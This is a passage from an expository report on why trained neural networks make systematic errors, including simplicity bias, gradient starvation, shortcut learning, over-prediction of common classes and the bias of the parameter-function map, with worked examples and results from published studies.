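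*Unlearnable phases of matter* (Kumar, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind in recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks that generate strings one digit at a time, much as language models generate text. In a simplified model, the researchers took random strings of n digits with an even number of ones and flipped each digit with probability r. Gradient descent has to find the exact solution, r = 0, but the slope of the loss shrinks roughly like (1 − 2r)^n. At r = 0.25, this factor is about 0.001 for ten digits and 2 × 10^(−15) for 49, so training would take impossibly long even though the model can represent the right answer.

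They also trained a convolutional network on simulated error checks from a quantum computer, arranged in a 7-by-7 grid, where the number of alarms is always even. Once the underlying error rate exceeded about 11%, the network failed to learn this rule. Kumar and colleagues proved that such rules are hard to learn for any method that uses only statistics of small groups of input variables, and argued that noisy gradient descent on large samples behaves like such a method. The argument doesn't cover the many real regularities that can be detected in small groups of variables.

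### When a network ignores a better feature

A third measure of simplicity is the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used this measure to build data sets in which they knew the complexity of every feature. In one data set, each example has 50 numbers. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separates the classes. Each of the other 49 also determines the class, but the two classes alternate in five bands along its range, so a classifier needs four cut-offs. Shah and colleagues then rotated the data so that no feature lined up with a single input.

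Replacing a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples breaks its link to the label. If a trained network relies on that feature, its outputs then become worse at ranking one class above the other, as measured by a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Randomising all 49 banded features left the score at 1, while randomising the simple feature alone lowered it to 0.5. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a fully connected network did so even with 249 banded features. The networks were able to learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples without the simple one.

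Ignoring 49 features does not reduce accuracy as long as the remaining one is reliable. In another data set, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. The other features had seven bands and still determined every label. After a search over four training settings, the networks reached 94% to 95% on test data. Randomising the simple feature reduced this to about 50%, which indicates that they had learned it instead of the more accurate features. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so a changed environment cannot explain the errors.

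Ensembles that averaged independently trained networks still relied only on the simple feature, so the mistake is part of what this report calls the average error. Shah and colleagues found a similar result with images. They placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs by the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

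The preference for simple features begins in the first few steps of training. Suppose a feature has three bands, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 or 1 equally often. Multiplying this feature by the label (+1 or −1) and averaging over the examples gives 0. The same average is 1 for a simple feature that always equals the label. A network with small random weights responds mostly to these averages at first, so it starts to learn the simple feature and learns very little about the banded one. For a network with one hidden layer trained on such data, Shah and colleagues proved that within a few steps the weights on the simple feature become roughly √d times as large as those on the banded one, where d is the number of inputs. By then the test error is close to zero.

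The main weakness of this evidence is that the data are artificial. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that because there was no general definition of a "feature", earlier researchers had to demonstrate the effect on data sets where the features were easy to define. They supply a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. In ordinary photographs or text, the simplest feature is rarely as distinct as a digit pasted above a truck, so these experiments show that a network can ignore a better feature, but not how often it does.

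### Gradient starvation

It might seem that a network would turn to the remaining features once it had learned the easiest one. The logistic loss, which is the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss used for most classifiers, works against this. Suppose a model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, and let u again be the prediction times the label. The loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), so a gradient step changes w2 in proportion to

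label × x2 / (1 + e^u).

The factor 1/(1 + e^u) depends on how firmly the model as a whole classifies the example, not on how much x2 has contributed. It is 0.5 when u = 0 and 0.0067 when u = 5. If the model has learned x1 well enough to bring u to 5, the example changes w2 only about 1/75 as much as it did at the start, even if x2 predicts the label perfectly.

Suppose that in every example the first feature has magnitude 3 and the second has magnitude 1, with signs that match the label. If both weights start at zero, w1 stays three times as large as w2. When u reaches 5, w1 is 1.5 and w2 is 0.5. Without the first feature, w2 would have to reach 5 to give the same u. If the first feature had magnitude 7 instead of 3, w2 would reach only 0.1.

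Gradient starvation is a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength when a very wide network, whose outputs are almost linear in its weights, is trained with cross-entropy and a small penalty on the weights.

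The effect also appeared in a network of 500 hidden units trained on points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network learned that line and ignored the vertical coordinate. Training for longer, adding standard regularisers, using Adam and changing the architecture did not bring back the curved boundary.

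The straight line passes very close to the training points, despite the theorems that gradient descent widens the margin. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that in a deep network those theorems concern the margin in the space of the hidden units. That margin can be wide even when the margin in the original inputs is narrow.

Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy, replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. In one test, networks had to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.

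The networks trained with and without spectral decoupling both scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, so both had learned the misleading colour rule. But the network trained with spectral decoupling made less confident predictions from colour and had also learned the shapes, which outweighed colour. The comparison is limited because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test environment. Also, 25% of the labels were random noise, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour was the better predictor in training, and even a perfect optimiser would have used it.

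### Why longer training may not help

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not where people later use the model, and relying on one is called a shortcut. Shortcuts are harder to explain when the right feature determines the label completely, because the spurious feature then adds no information. Hair colour determines whether someone in a photograph is blond, yet classifiers trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, still rely on gender.

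Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a linear version of this problem. One input always equals the label, +1 or −1. A spurious input is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The other 298 inputs are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the spurious input matched the label's sign only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the data, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was around 10⁻⁹, but test accuracy was below 40%, worse than random guessing.

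The widest-margin result explains why. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of the smallest weights that give every example u ≥ 1, and those weights may use the wrong feature. Suppose there are ten examples, and the spurious input has the wrong sign in one. A weight of 0.1 on the spurious input gives nine examples u = 1 and leaves the tenth at −1. The classifier can correct the tenth with weights that match that example's noise. Its 300 noise values form a vector of length about 17, so weights with a norm of about 0.12 are enough to raise u by 2. These weights barely affect the other examples, whose noise is different. The total norm is about 0.15, or slightly more after allowing for the overlap between the examples' noise, while using the right input alone requires a weight of 1. On new examples the memorised noise is useless, and the sign of the spurious input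 decides the prediction.

Puli and colleagues proved that the widest-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the right one if the spurious input is large enough, exceptions to the spurious pattern are rare and there are enough noise inputs. This error can occur even when the model is not overparameterised, meaning it has fewer weights than training examples.

This explanation differs from both earlier ones. The two features are equally simple, since each needs a single cut-off, and the spurious one is easier to learn only because its values are larger. Puli and colleagues also note that their example violates an assumption of the gradient starvation theory. That theory describes a delay in learning, whereas here the solution that training approaches relies on the shortcut, so longer training brings the classifier closer to that wrong solution.

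They propose making u equal across examples instead of just large. The spurious feature raises u for most examples and lowers it for the exceptions, so any reliance on it makes the values unequal. In the linear problem with fewer inputs than examples, they proved that only the right feature can give every example the same u. They designed several losses that penalise values of u that are too large, and spectral decoupling turned out to have the same effect.

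They tried four such losses on three data sets and measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and spurious feature with the most errors. On CelebA, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. On Waterbirds, where bird photographs have misleading backgrounds, it rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CivilComments, where classifiers pick out toxic online comments and may rely on mentions of particular demographic groups, it rose from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%.

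Changing the loss reduced the errors without a change of optimiser, since all these models used Adam. Each average comes from only two runs, and the CelebA result for ordinary training varied widely between them. Tuning only the step size and the weight penalty also changed that result by more than 20 percentage points. Puli and colleagues attribute this to large values of both keeping the margins from growing.

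### Features that a network learns but hardly uses

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on the Waterbirds dataset in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using training images in which 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background, water or land. Accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. Even a network whose training images all had matching backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94% with the grey test backgrounds. This network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

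These networks had already learned from ImageNet, which might explain why they recognised birds so well. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on image pairs like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. They then replaced each network's last layer, which is a linear classifier applied to the features that earlier layers compute, with one trained on examples where the digit and the lower image were independent. The new classifier recovered the harder feature with high accuracy when the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but did less well with photographs of cars and trucks.

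The result is compatible with that of Shah and colleagues, because a network's earlier layers can represent a feature well without that feature affecting the output, if the last layer gives it almost no weight. The result also fits the analysis by Puli and colleagues, since a linear classifier can prefer a spurious feature even when the right one is directly available.

Some shortcuts can therefore be corrected with little computation. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the trained network and replace only its last layer, training the new one on a small data set in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. They report that this matches or outperforms methods that need more computation on standard tests, and that it makes large ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds and textures after minutes of training on one GPU. The method requires knowing which feature is spurious, or at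 least having data in which that feature doesn't predict the label.

Other remedies could make these errors worse. Chang and Khanna analysed sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flatter solutions, and concluded that it strengthens SGD's preference for shared features, which may include a background or a colour.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never learned. The original training data then have to change, though perhaps not by much. When the digit disagreed with the label in 1% of the training images, Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the harder feature almost as accurately as they could from a network trained without the digits, even for the cars and trucks.

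## Why trained models over-predict the common case

A model can make systematic errors even when no feature is misleading. If one class is more common than another in the training data, the model may predict it even more often than it occurs, which is the simplest form of bias amplification. Gradient descent removes the average error in the probabilities a model assigns, even though it works by lowering the average loss over examples that come mostly from the common class.

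### From probabilities to predictions

A logistic regression model gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))), where b is a constant offset. The cross-entropy loss on an example is −log p if its label y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if its label is 0. In both cases the slope with respect to b is p − y, so the slope of the average loss over the training set is the mean of p − y. Gradient descent adjusts b until this mean is zero, at which point the mean predicted probability equals the share of class 1 in the training data.

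The same holds within groups that the model can identify. The slope for a weight wj is the average of (p − y)·xj. If xj is 1 for women and 0 for men, this average is zero only when the signed errors for women cancel out, and those for men must then cancel out too. The last layer of a deep classifier has the same form, so the same argument applies if training converges and there is no penalty on the offset. When the classes are separable, the average approaches zero without reaching it.

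The skew can return when someone turns the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. Suppose it rains on 75% of days and the inputs contain no information about which days. A fully trained model gives rain a probability of 0.75 every day, which is right on average. If it has to name the more likely outcome, it predicts rain every day. This is the most accurate policy, and it is correct on 75% of days. Predicting rain on a random 75% of days would match the true frequency but be correct on only 62.5% of days.

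Leino and colleagues measure this skew as the mean signed error of the predicted labels h(x), B = E[h(x) − y]. In the rain example, B is 0.25. They calculate B for the best possible classifier when the inputs of each class follow a bell curve of the same width. B then depends only on the share of class 1, written here as s, and the distance D between the two class means in standard deviations.

Take s = 3/4 and D = 1/2, with class 0 centred on 0 and class 1 on 0.5. The log-odds of class 1 for an input x are

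log 3 + x/2 − 1/8,

which is positive when x is above about −1.95. Of the inputs in class 0, 97.4% lie above this cut-off, as do 99.3% of those in class 1. The best classifier therefore predicts class 1 for 98.8% of inputs, although only 75% belong to it, and recognises fewer than 3% of the inputs in class 0.

Moving the cut-off until the classifier predicts class 1 exactly 75% of the time would reduce its accuracy from 75.1% to about 69%. More informative inputs reduce the skew without lowering accuracy. At D = 2 the best classifier predicts class 1 for 78.6% of inputs, and at s = 1/2 it has no skew at any distance. Leino and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real data with a simple statistical classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes. B was 0.12 on a data set about drug use, where D was 0.86 and the common class made up 78% of examples, and 0.04 on one about banknotes, where D was 1.87 and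 the common class made up 56%. This part of the skew comes from the data and from the aim of maximising accuracy, so changing the optimiser would not remove it without losing accuracy.

### Skew when the classes are balanced

Leino and colleagues also found a skew toward one class in predictions that the best classifier would not have. They generated balanced data with one strong feature pointing to each class and many weak features pointing to class 1. Every feature's mean differed by 1 between the classes, but the weak features varied much more within each class. Logistic regression trained with SGD gave the weak features too much weight and predicted class 1 too often. The skew grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples.

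The first step of gradient descent shows how this can happen. With all weights at zero, the model gives every example a probability of 0.5, and the gradient for each weight depends only on the difference between that feature's two class means. If the difference is the same for both features, a weak feature with variance 3 therefore gets as much weight as a strong one with variance 1, whereas the best classifier would give it a third as much. The offset does not change, because the classes are balanced and their errors cancel.

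Suppose there are 1,000 weak features, each with mean 1 in class 1 and mean 0 in class 0. After this step, the model's scores are far above zero for class 1 but centred almost exactly on zero for class 0, so it misclassifies about half of the class 0 inputs. The model predicts class 1 for about 75% of all inputs, which makes B about 0.25, and its accuracy is also about 75%. In a test with these features, Leino and colleagues measured a B of 0.241 and an accuracy of 74.9% after training.

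The close match suggests that the offset is an important part of the problem. Subtracting each feature's average from its values before training puts the two class means equally far on either side of zero, so the same first step favours neither class. Large weights on weak features would still cause errors, but by symmetry these would cancel between the classes on average. Without this subtraction, the offset has to move a long way to compensate for the weak features, and a model with more features than examples can fit its training set before that happens. Once the training errors are close to zero, the offset changes little.

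Leino and colleagues acknowledge that methods other than SGD may also overestimate weak features. Even an exact fit can do so, because the weights grow without limit if a small sample is separable. But doubling every weight and the offset does not change any yes-or-no prediction, so overestimation by itself does not skew predictions.

Their direct comparison indicates that the optimiser is partly responsible for the skew. With the same logistic loss, L-BFGS produced a weaker skew than SGD, and in fewer of the data configurations. A linear support vector machine had little skew when trained with its usual solver, but as much as logistic regression when trained with SGD. The solvers may also have differed in their weight penalties and in how close they came to the minimum, so the comparison does not fully isolate the optimiser's effect. Still, the amount of skew differed between solvers with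 the same loss and data, and the data alone cannot explain that difference.

Leino and colleagues proposed removing the weak features after training. In a deep network, they treated the inputs to the last layer as the features. They kept those that pushed the output most strongly towards each class, choosing the number that gave the smallest skew without reducing accuracy on the training data. They tested this on a network that predicted the label "attractive" for the celebrity portraits in CelebA, where 50.4% of images had the label. The skew fell from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2, while accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%.

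The remedy is better supported than the explanation behind it. Because the method searches for the smallest skew, its success is weak evidence about what caused the skew. The number of features on each side is evidently not enough to predict the skew. In the CelebA network, only 50.2% of the features pointed towards the over-predicted class, and a simpler method that balanced the number of features on each side changed nothing. In a prostate cancer data set, only 44.4% of the features pointed towards the over-predicted class, yet the model predicted that class about 47 percentage points too often. This model had barely learned the task, with an accuracy of 52.7%, and selecting features raised its accuracy to 90.2%.

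### Amplified associations

A model can predict every class at the right overall rate and still exaggerate how strongly a class is associated with a group of people. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives a well-known example, which Leino and colleagues recount. In a set of labelled photographs, 67% of the people cooking were women, but in the model's predictions the share rose to 83%. Choosing the likelier label could cause such a rise by itself, because a classifier that couldn't make out a cook's gender would always guess "woman". Researchers have since looked at this kind of exaggeration in other systems, including image generators.

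*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used a later measure, by Wang and Russakovsky, that allows for groups of different sizes. For each group and class, it takes the difference between the predicted and true rates of the class within the group. The difference counts as positive if the predictions strengthen the association between group and class in the data, and as negative if they weaken it. The measure is the average of these signed differences. Suppose the positive class makes up 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group, and a model predicts it for 88% of the first and 12% of the second. The measure is 0.08, but B is zero because the overall predicted and true rates are both 50%.

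Hall and colleagues built image data in which they could control the association between group and class. They randomly divided the classes of a standard data set into positive and negative, and created two groups by inverting some images, as in a photographic negative. In one setting they inverted 20% of the images in the positive class and 80% of those in the negative class. The inversion was easy to recognise and had no causal connection with the class. The amplification they report is an average error over at least 20 trained models.

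When group and class were not associated in the data, the models showed no amplification. Amplification grew with the strength of the association until group and class coincided almost completely, which left little to exaggerate. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, amplification was strongest early in training. The network quickly became accurate on images that fitted the association and improved only slowly on the others. Amplification then declined, but rose slightly each time the step size was reduced.

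This looks like simplicity bias, with simplicity measured by how easily a network recognises a property. Hall and colleagues tested this by swapping the class and the group, so that the network had to predict whether an image was inverted and the pictured object defined the group. The early amplification turned into dampening, meaning the predictions were less strongly associated with the group than the true labels were. In another test, they blended two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group. The models dampened the association when the group's photograph was faint and amplified it when that photograph dominated. Early training therefore amplifies associations only with groups that are easier to recognise than the class.

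Amplification was lowest in networks of intermediate capacity and rose in smaller and larger ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks have to rely on the easy feature, while large ones can use it to become more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Models trained on very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they hadn't learned the association reliably. The penalty on large weights that gave the least amplification was nearly three times as large as the one that gave the best accuracy. All these experiments used two classes and artificial groups.

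### Why the rare class comes last

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks first learn to give the same answer to every input. With squared error, the best such answer is the average label. If 75% of labels are 1, a network at this stage outputs about 0.75 for everything, so a cut-off at 0.5 assigns every input to class 1.

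The explanation extends the theory that deep linear networks learn stronger modes first. An offset acts as an extra input that always equals 1, which strengthens the mode that all examples share. Rubruck and colleagues proved that, for data with enough symmetry between examples, the network learns this shared mode before the modes that distinguish them. They found the same early phase in convolutional networks trained on images, in networks without offsets whose inputs were correlated, and in people who learned a similar task over three days. A fully trained network has left this phase, so the phase explains errors only in models whose training stopped early or whose inputs carry little information about the correct output.

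A model's performance on a rare class can get worse before it improves. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (*A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, 2022) trained a classifier on data with 60 examples of one class for every example of the other. Within the first epoch, it recognised every training example of the common class and none of the rare one.

To see why, let g be the gradient of the rare class's part of the loss and G that of the common class's part. A small step of size η moves the weights by −η(g + G), which changes the rare class's loss by approximately

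−η‖g‖²(1 + C·cos α),

where C is the length of G divided by the length of g, and α is the angle between them. The loss falls only if the bracket is positive. When the gradients are equally long, this holds at any angle below 180°. Early in training C is roughly the ratio of class sizes, and at C = 60 the angle must be below about 91°. If the classes pull even slightly against each other, the rare class loses until the common class's gradient has shrunk.

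Francazi and colleagues tested this by scaling the two gradients to equal length before adding them. With full-batch training, the initial drop disappeared, and within about 200 epochs the model surpassed the best result that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. With small batches, scaling alone did not prevent the drop, because the few rare examples in a batch gave a noisy direction. Filling every batch with equal numbers of examples from each class prevented it.

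These remedies do not show that the optimiser caused the problem, because they also change the goal of training. Ordinary gradient descent stops where g and G cancel. With rescaled gradients, the step is zero wherever g and G point in opposite directions, even if their lengths differ, so the result need not minimise the original loss. Francazi and colleagues also note that the ratio of gradient lengths matters more than the class sizes, so a class that is harder to learn could cause a similar imbalance.

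Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, ask how long a model takes to recover. They divide the loss into a majority part L1 and a minority part L0, and compare a minimum of L1 alone, which they call a stereotypical predictor, with a minimum of L1 + L0. Let τ be an upper limit on the gradient and curvature of L0, and let δ be a lower limit on the size of the curvature of L1 wherever its gradient is small. If τ is small enough, every stereotypical predictor has a partner that minimises the full loss, and the distance between their weights is at most

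4τ/δ.

For example, with τ = 0.01 and δ = 1, the two are within 0.04 of each other. Bachoc and colleagues also proved that a step that lowers the full loss also lowers the majority's loss, except in small regions around the points where the gradient of L1 is zero. Training can therefore look much as it would without the minority until it nears a stereotype.

A version of one of their examples has a single weight x, a majority loss of ½x², and a minority loss of ½r(x − 1)², with r = 0.01. The majority's loss is lowest at x = 0, the minority's at x = 1, and the full loss at r/(1 + r), or about 0.0099. Starting from −2 with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach the stereotype at 0, then roughly 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance to the full loss's minimum. With r = 0.0001, reaching the stereotype takes about 990 steps.

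However, the extra steps barely help the minority in this example. Moving from 0 to 0.0099 lowers its loss by only 2%, because the minority has so little influence on the full loss. Longer training can help much more when one model can fit both groups, as an overparameterised network usually can. Bachoc and colleagues tested a ResNet18, a standard image network, on a data set of cars and trucks in which they had reduced cars to about 3% of the examples. They first trained on the majority alone and then on the full data set. The second phase changed the weights by only 0.6% of their norm but took 469 epochs.

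The theorem does not fully cover such networks. It requires isolated minima, but the exact fits of an overparameterised network often form a continuous family, like the line of solutions in the two-weight example. A penalty on the weights can fix this problem, but the main experiments did not use one.

In those experiments, Bachoc and colleagues kept only a fraction of the images in one CIFAR-10 class and measured how much longer that class took to reach 90% training accuracy than the training set as a whole. When they trained a ResNet18 with 1% of the class, or 50 images, the rare class took 292% longer, almost four times as long. Its accuracy stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. With AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, the rare class took 465% longer. The table gives the extra training time, in percent, for networks tested with both optimisers.

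| Network | SGD, 1% kept | SGD, 10% | SGD, 30% | AdamW, 1% kept | AdamW, 10% | AdamW, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 450 | 275 | 166 | 326 | 310 | 214 |
| VGG11 | 291 | 171 | 114 | 401 | 244 | 169 |
| ResNet18 | 292 | 164 | 113 | 465 | 342 | 209 |
| ResNet50 | 157 | 86 | 68 | 369 | 327 | 219 |
| ResNet101 | 145 | 90 | 64 | 220 | 192 | 172 |

These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Fifty images are about 0.1% of the training set, so a network can reach 90% overall accuracy without recognising any of them. With a 99% threshold, the extra time for the ResNet18 with SGD fell from 292% to 61%. AdamW often reached the overall threshold sooner, so the same delay is a larger percentage. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that an adaptive optimiser removes the delay in these image networks, but Adam does better than SGD on rare words in text.

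Bachoc and colleagues found a similar delay with XGBoost, which adds one decision tree after another to reduce the loss and has no network weights. In their census data, high-income women made up about 3% of the training set. As they added trees, training accuracy rose from 55% to 85% for this group and from 89% to 94% for everyone else. XGBoost also follows gradients of the loss, so it isn't a completely independent test. But the result makes it unlikely that the delay depends on how gradient descent updates a network's weights. The more likely cause is an objective that counts every example equally.

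The census results also show the limits of longer training. On new data, accuracy for high-income women rose only from 53% to 60%, and stopped improving early while training accuracy continued to rise. The additional trees mostly learned details of the women in the training set. Lower training error on a rare group is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to recognise it.

### Larger models and rare groups

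In the table, the rare class's training accuracy generally caught up sooner in larger networks, but larger models can do worse on new examples from rare groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in simulations and on two image data sets with spurious features, in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Increasing a model's size beyond what it needed to fit its training data could raise the test error on minority groups while lowering the average test error.

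They traced the effect to the relative sizes of the groups and to how clear a signal the spurious feature gives. In a linear model, they showed that training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. A model can use the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions, as in the linear problem of Puli and colleagues. If the right feature is noisy, using it instead may require memorising more examples.

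The standard remedy is to give minority examples more weight in the loss, but Sagawa and colleagues report that this fails in overparameterised models. The margin theorem may explain why. Multiplying an example's loss by 60 turns e^(−u) into e^(−(u − 4.1)), since log 60 is about 4.1. That shift of 4.1 matters when u is near zero, but hardly at all once the model's weights have grown and u is 40. Training then approaches the same boundary as it would without the extra weighting.

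In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, discarding part of the majority worked better, with low minority error even in overparameterised models. It weakens the link between the spurious feature and the label, so a model that used that feature would have to memorise a larger share of the remaining examples. It also loses the information in the discarded data, and they describe a tension between using large models and using all the training data.

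Their finding that overparameterisation does harm may not apply to ordinary training, because they showed it for an objective that gives minority groups extra weight, as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) points out. The paper also proves that regression involves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss. Relying on the feature can lower the loss on new data from the same source as the training data, so the feature that makes a model fail on the minority may also be part of why it does well on average.

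## The case that network architecture, not the optimiser, sets the bias

Some of the preferences described so far appear with several different optimisers, and one group of researchers concludes that the optimiser is not the main cause. They argue that most of the weight settings that fit a typical data set produce simple functions. On this view, gradient descent is mainly an efficient way to find a setting that fits, and the network's architecture determines which function that setting is likely to produce.

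A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, illustrates the idea. The unit outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 functions from the four possible inputs to 0 or 1, and the unit can compute 14 of them. If both weights and the offset b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the unit outputs 1 for every input with probability 13/48, about 27%, and 0 for every input with the same probability. It computes AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, with probability 1/48. The two constant functions together have a probability of more than one half, compared with one eighth if all 16 functions were equally likely.

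Suppose the training data are the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled 1. Three of the unit's functions fit these data. One always outputs 1 (probability 13/48), one outputs 0 only for (0, 0), which is the OR function (2/48), and one outputs 0 only for (1, 1) (1/48). A search that picks at random among the weight settings that fit will answer 1 for the input (0, 0) in 14 cases out of 16. If the right function is OR, the average error on that input is 0.875, and averaging over more runs does not reduce it. A unit without the offset always outputs 0 for (0, 0), so it never makes this mistake.

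Training the unit with the offset by gradient descent on the logistic loss produces the same error. Training approaches the widest-margin solution. If the offset counts as a weight, this solution has both weights at 1/3 and b at 2/3, so after enough training the unit outputs 1 for (0, 0) in every run. A systematic error in a trained network therefore does not by itself show whether the optimiser or the architecture caused it.

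### Why random weights favour simple functions

The parameter-function map is the correspondence between a network's weight settings and the functions they compute. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that this map gives simple functions far more than an equal share of the settings. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f. They applied a general bound,

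P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + c),

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and c are constants that depend on the network but not on f. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the function's table of values. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so they approximated it with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns that a compression algorithm finds in the table.

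Bounds of this kind rest on a coding argument. Suppose a function turns up once in 1,024 random draws. At most 1,024 functions can be that common, so about ten binary digits can identify it, given a description of the network. Its complexity is at most about ten digits plus the length of that description, which is short because a simple program can lay out even a large network. A function that needs many more digits must be rarer. If a is 1, every ten extra digits of complexity lower the ceiling on P(f) by a factor of about 1,000.

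The bound applies only if the map is nonlinear, has many more weight settings than functions, and does not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs. It is also only an upper limit, which would hold even if every function were equally likely. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that a map is biased, so they measured the bias directly.

Researchers tested a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed a formula in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the most common function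 appears in about 1.1% of draws. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39), roughly 4 × 10^36 times smaller, and the same function would almost certainly never have appeared twice. All the common functions had low complexity.

The formula also implies that most random settings of this network do not compute one of the simplest functions. The thousand most common functions would together make up only about 8% of draws, and it would take about the 10^19 most common to make up half. The 10^19 estimate extrapolates far beyond what ten billion draws can confirm.

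The online post *a brief note on simplicity bias 1* objects that it is unclear exactly what "biased towards simplicity" means. This matters because the bound implies only that each complex function is rare, not that every simple function is common or that a typical random network computes a simple function.

To get from random weights to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD picks almost uniformly among the weight settings that fit the training data. Counting arguments about which goals a trained model will have rely on a similar assumption. It leads to a guarantee about errors on new data. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. Leaving out a small correction, the expected error ε satisfies

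−ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln(1/P(S))/m.

If a network were equally likely to produce every two-class labelling of the m examples, P(S) would be 2^(−m) and the guaranteed maximum error would be 50%, no better than guessing. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, the guaranteed maximum error was 13.4% and the measured error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%.

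These guarantees depend on the variance of the random weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the much smaller variance they measured in networks trained with SGD, every guarantee was worse than 50%. They suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than random sampling would, which is what those who attribute the bias to the optimiser claim.

### Comparing SGD with random sampling

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) tested the assumption on larger networks. For each function that fits the training data, the paper compared two probabilities: that training reaches the function, and that random weights compute it, given that those weights fit the data.

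To estimate the first probability, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights and counted how often each function appeared. They usually stopped a run as soon as the network classified every training example correctly. They identified a function by the labels it gave to a small test set, so with 100 test examples in two classes, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

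The second probability is P(f)/P(S) for any function that fits. Drawing random weights until they fit thousands of images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used Gaussian processes. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, the outputs of randomly weighted copies approach a joint Gaussian distribution. With squared error, the researchers could condition this distribution exactly on the training labels and draw functions from the result. With cross-entropy, they needed a further approximation.

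The main test used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. For functions that appeared often, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. The mean test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with the Gaussian process.

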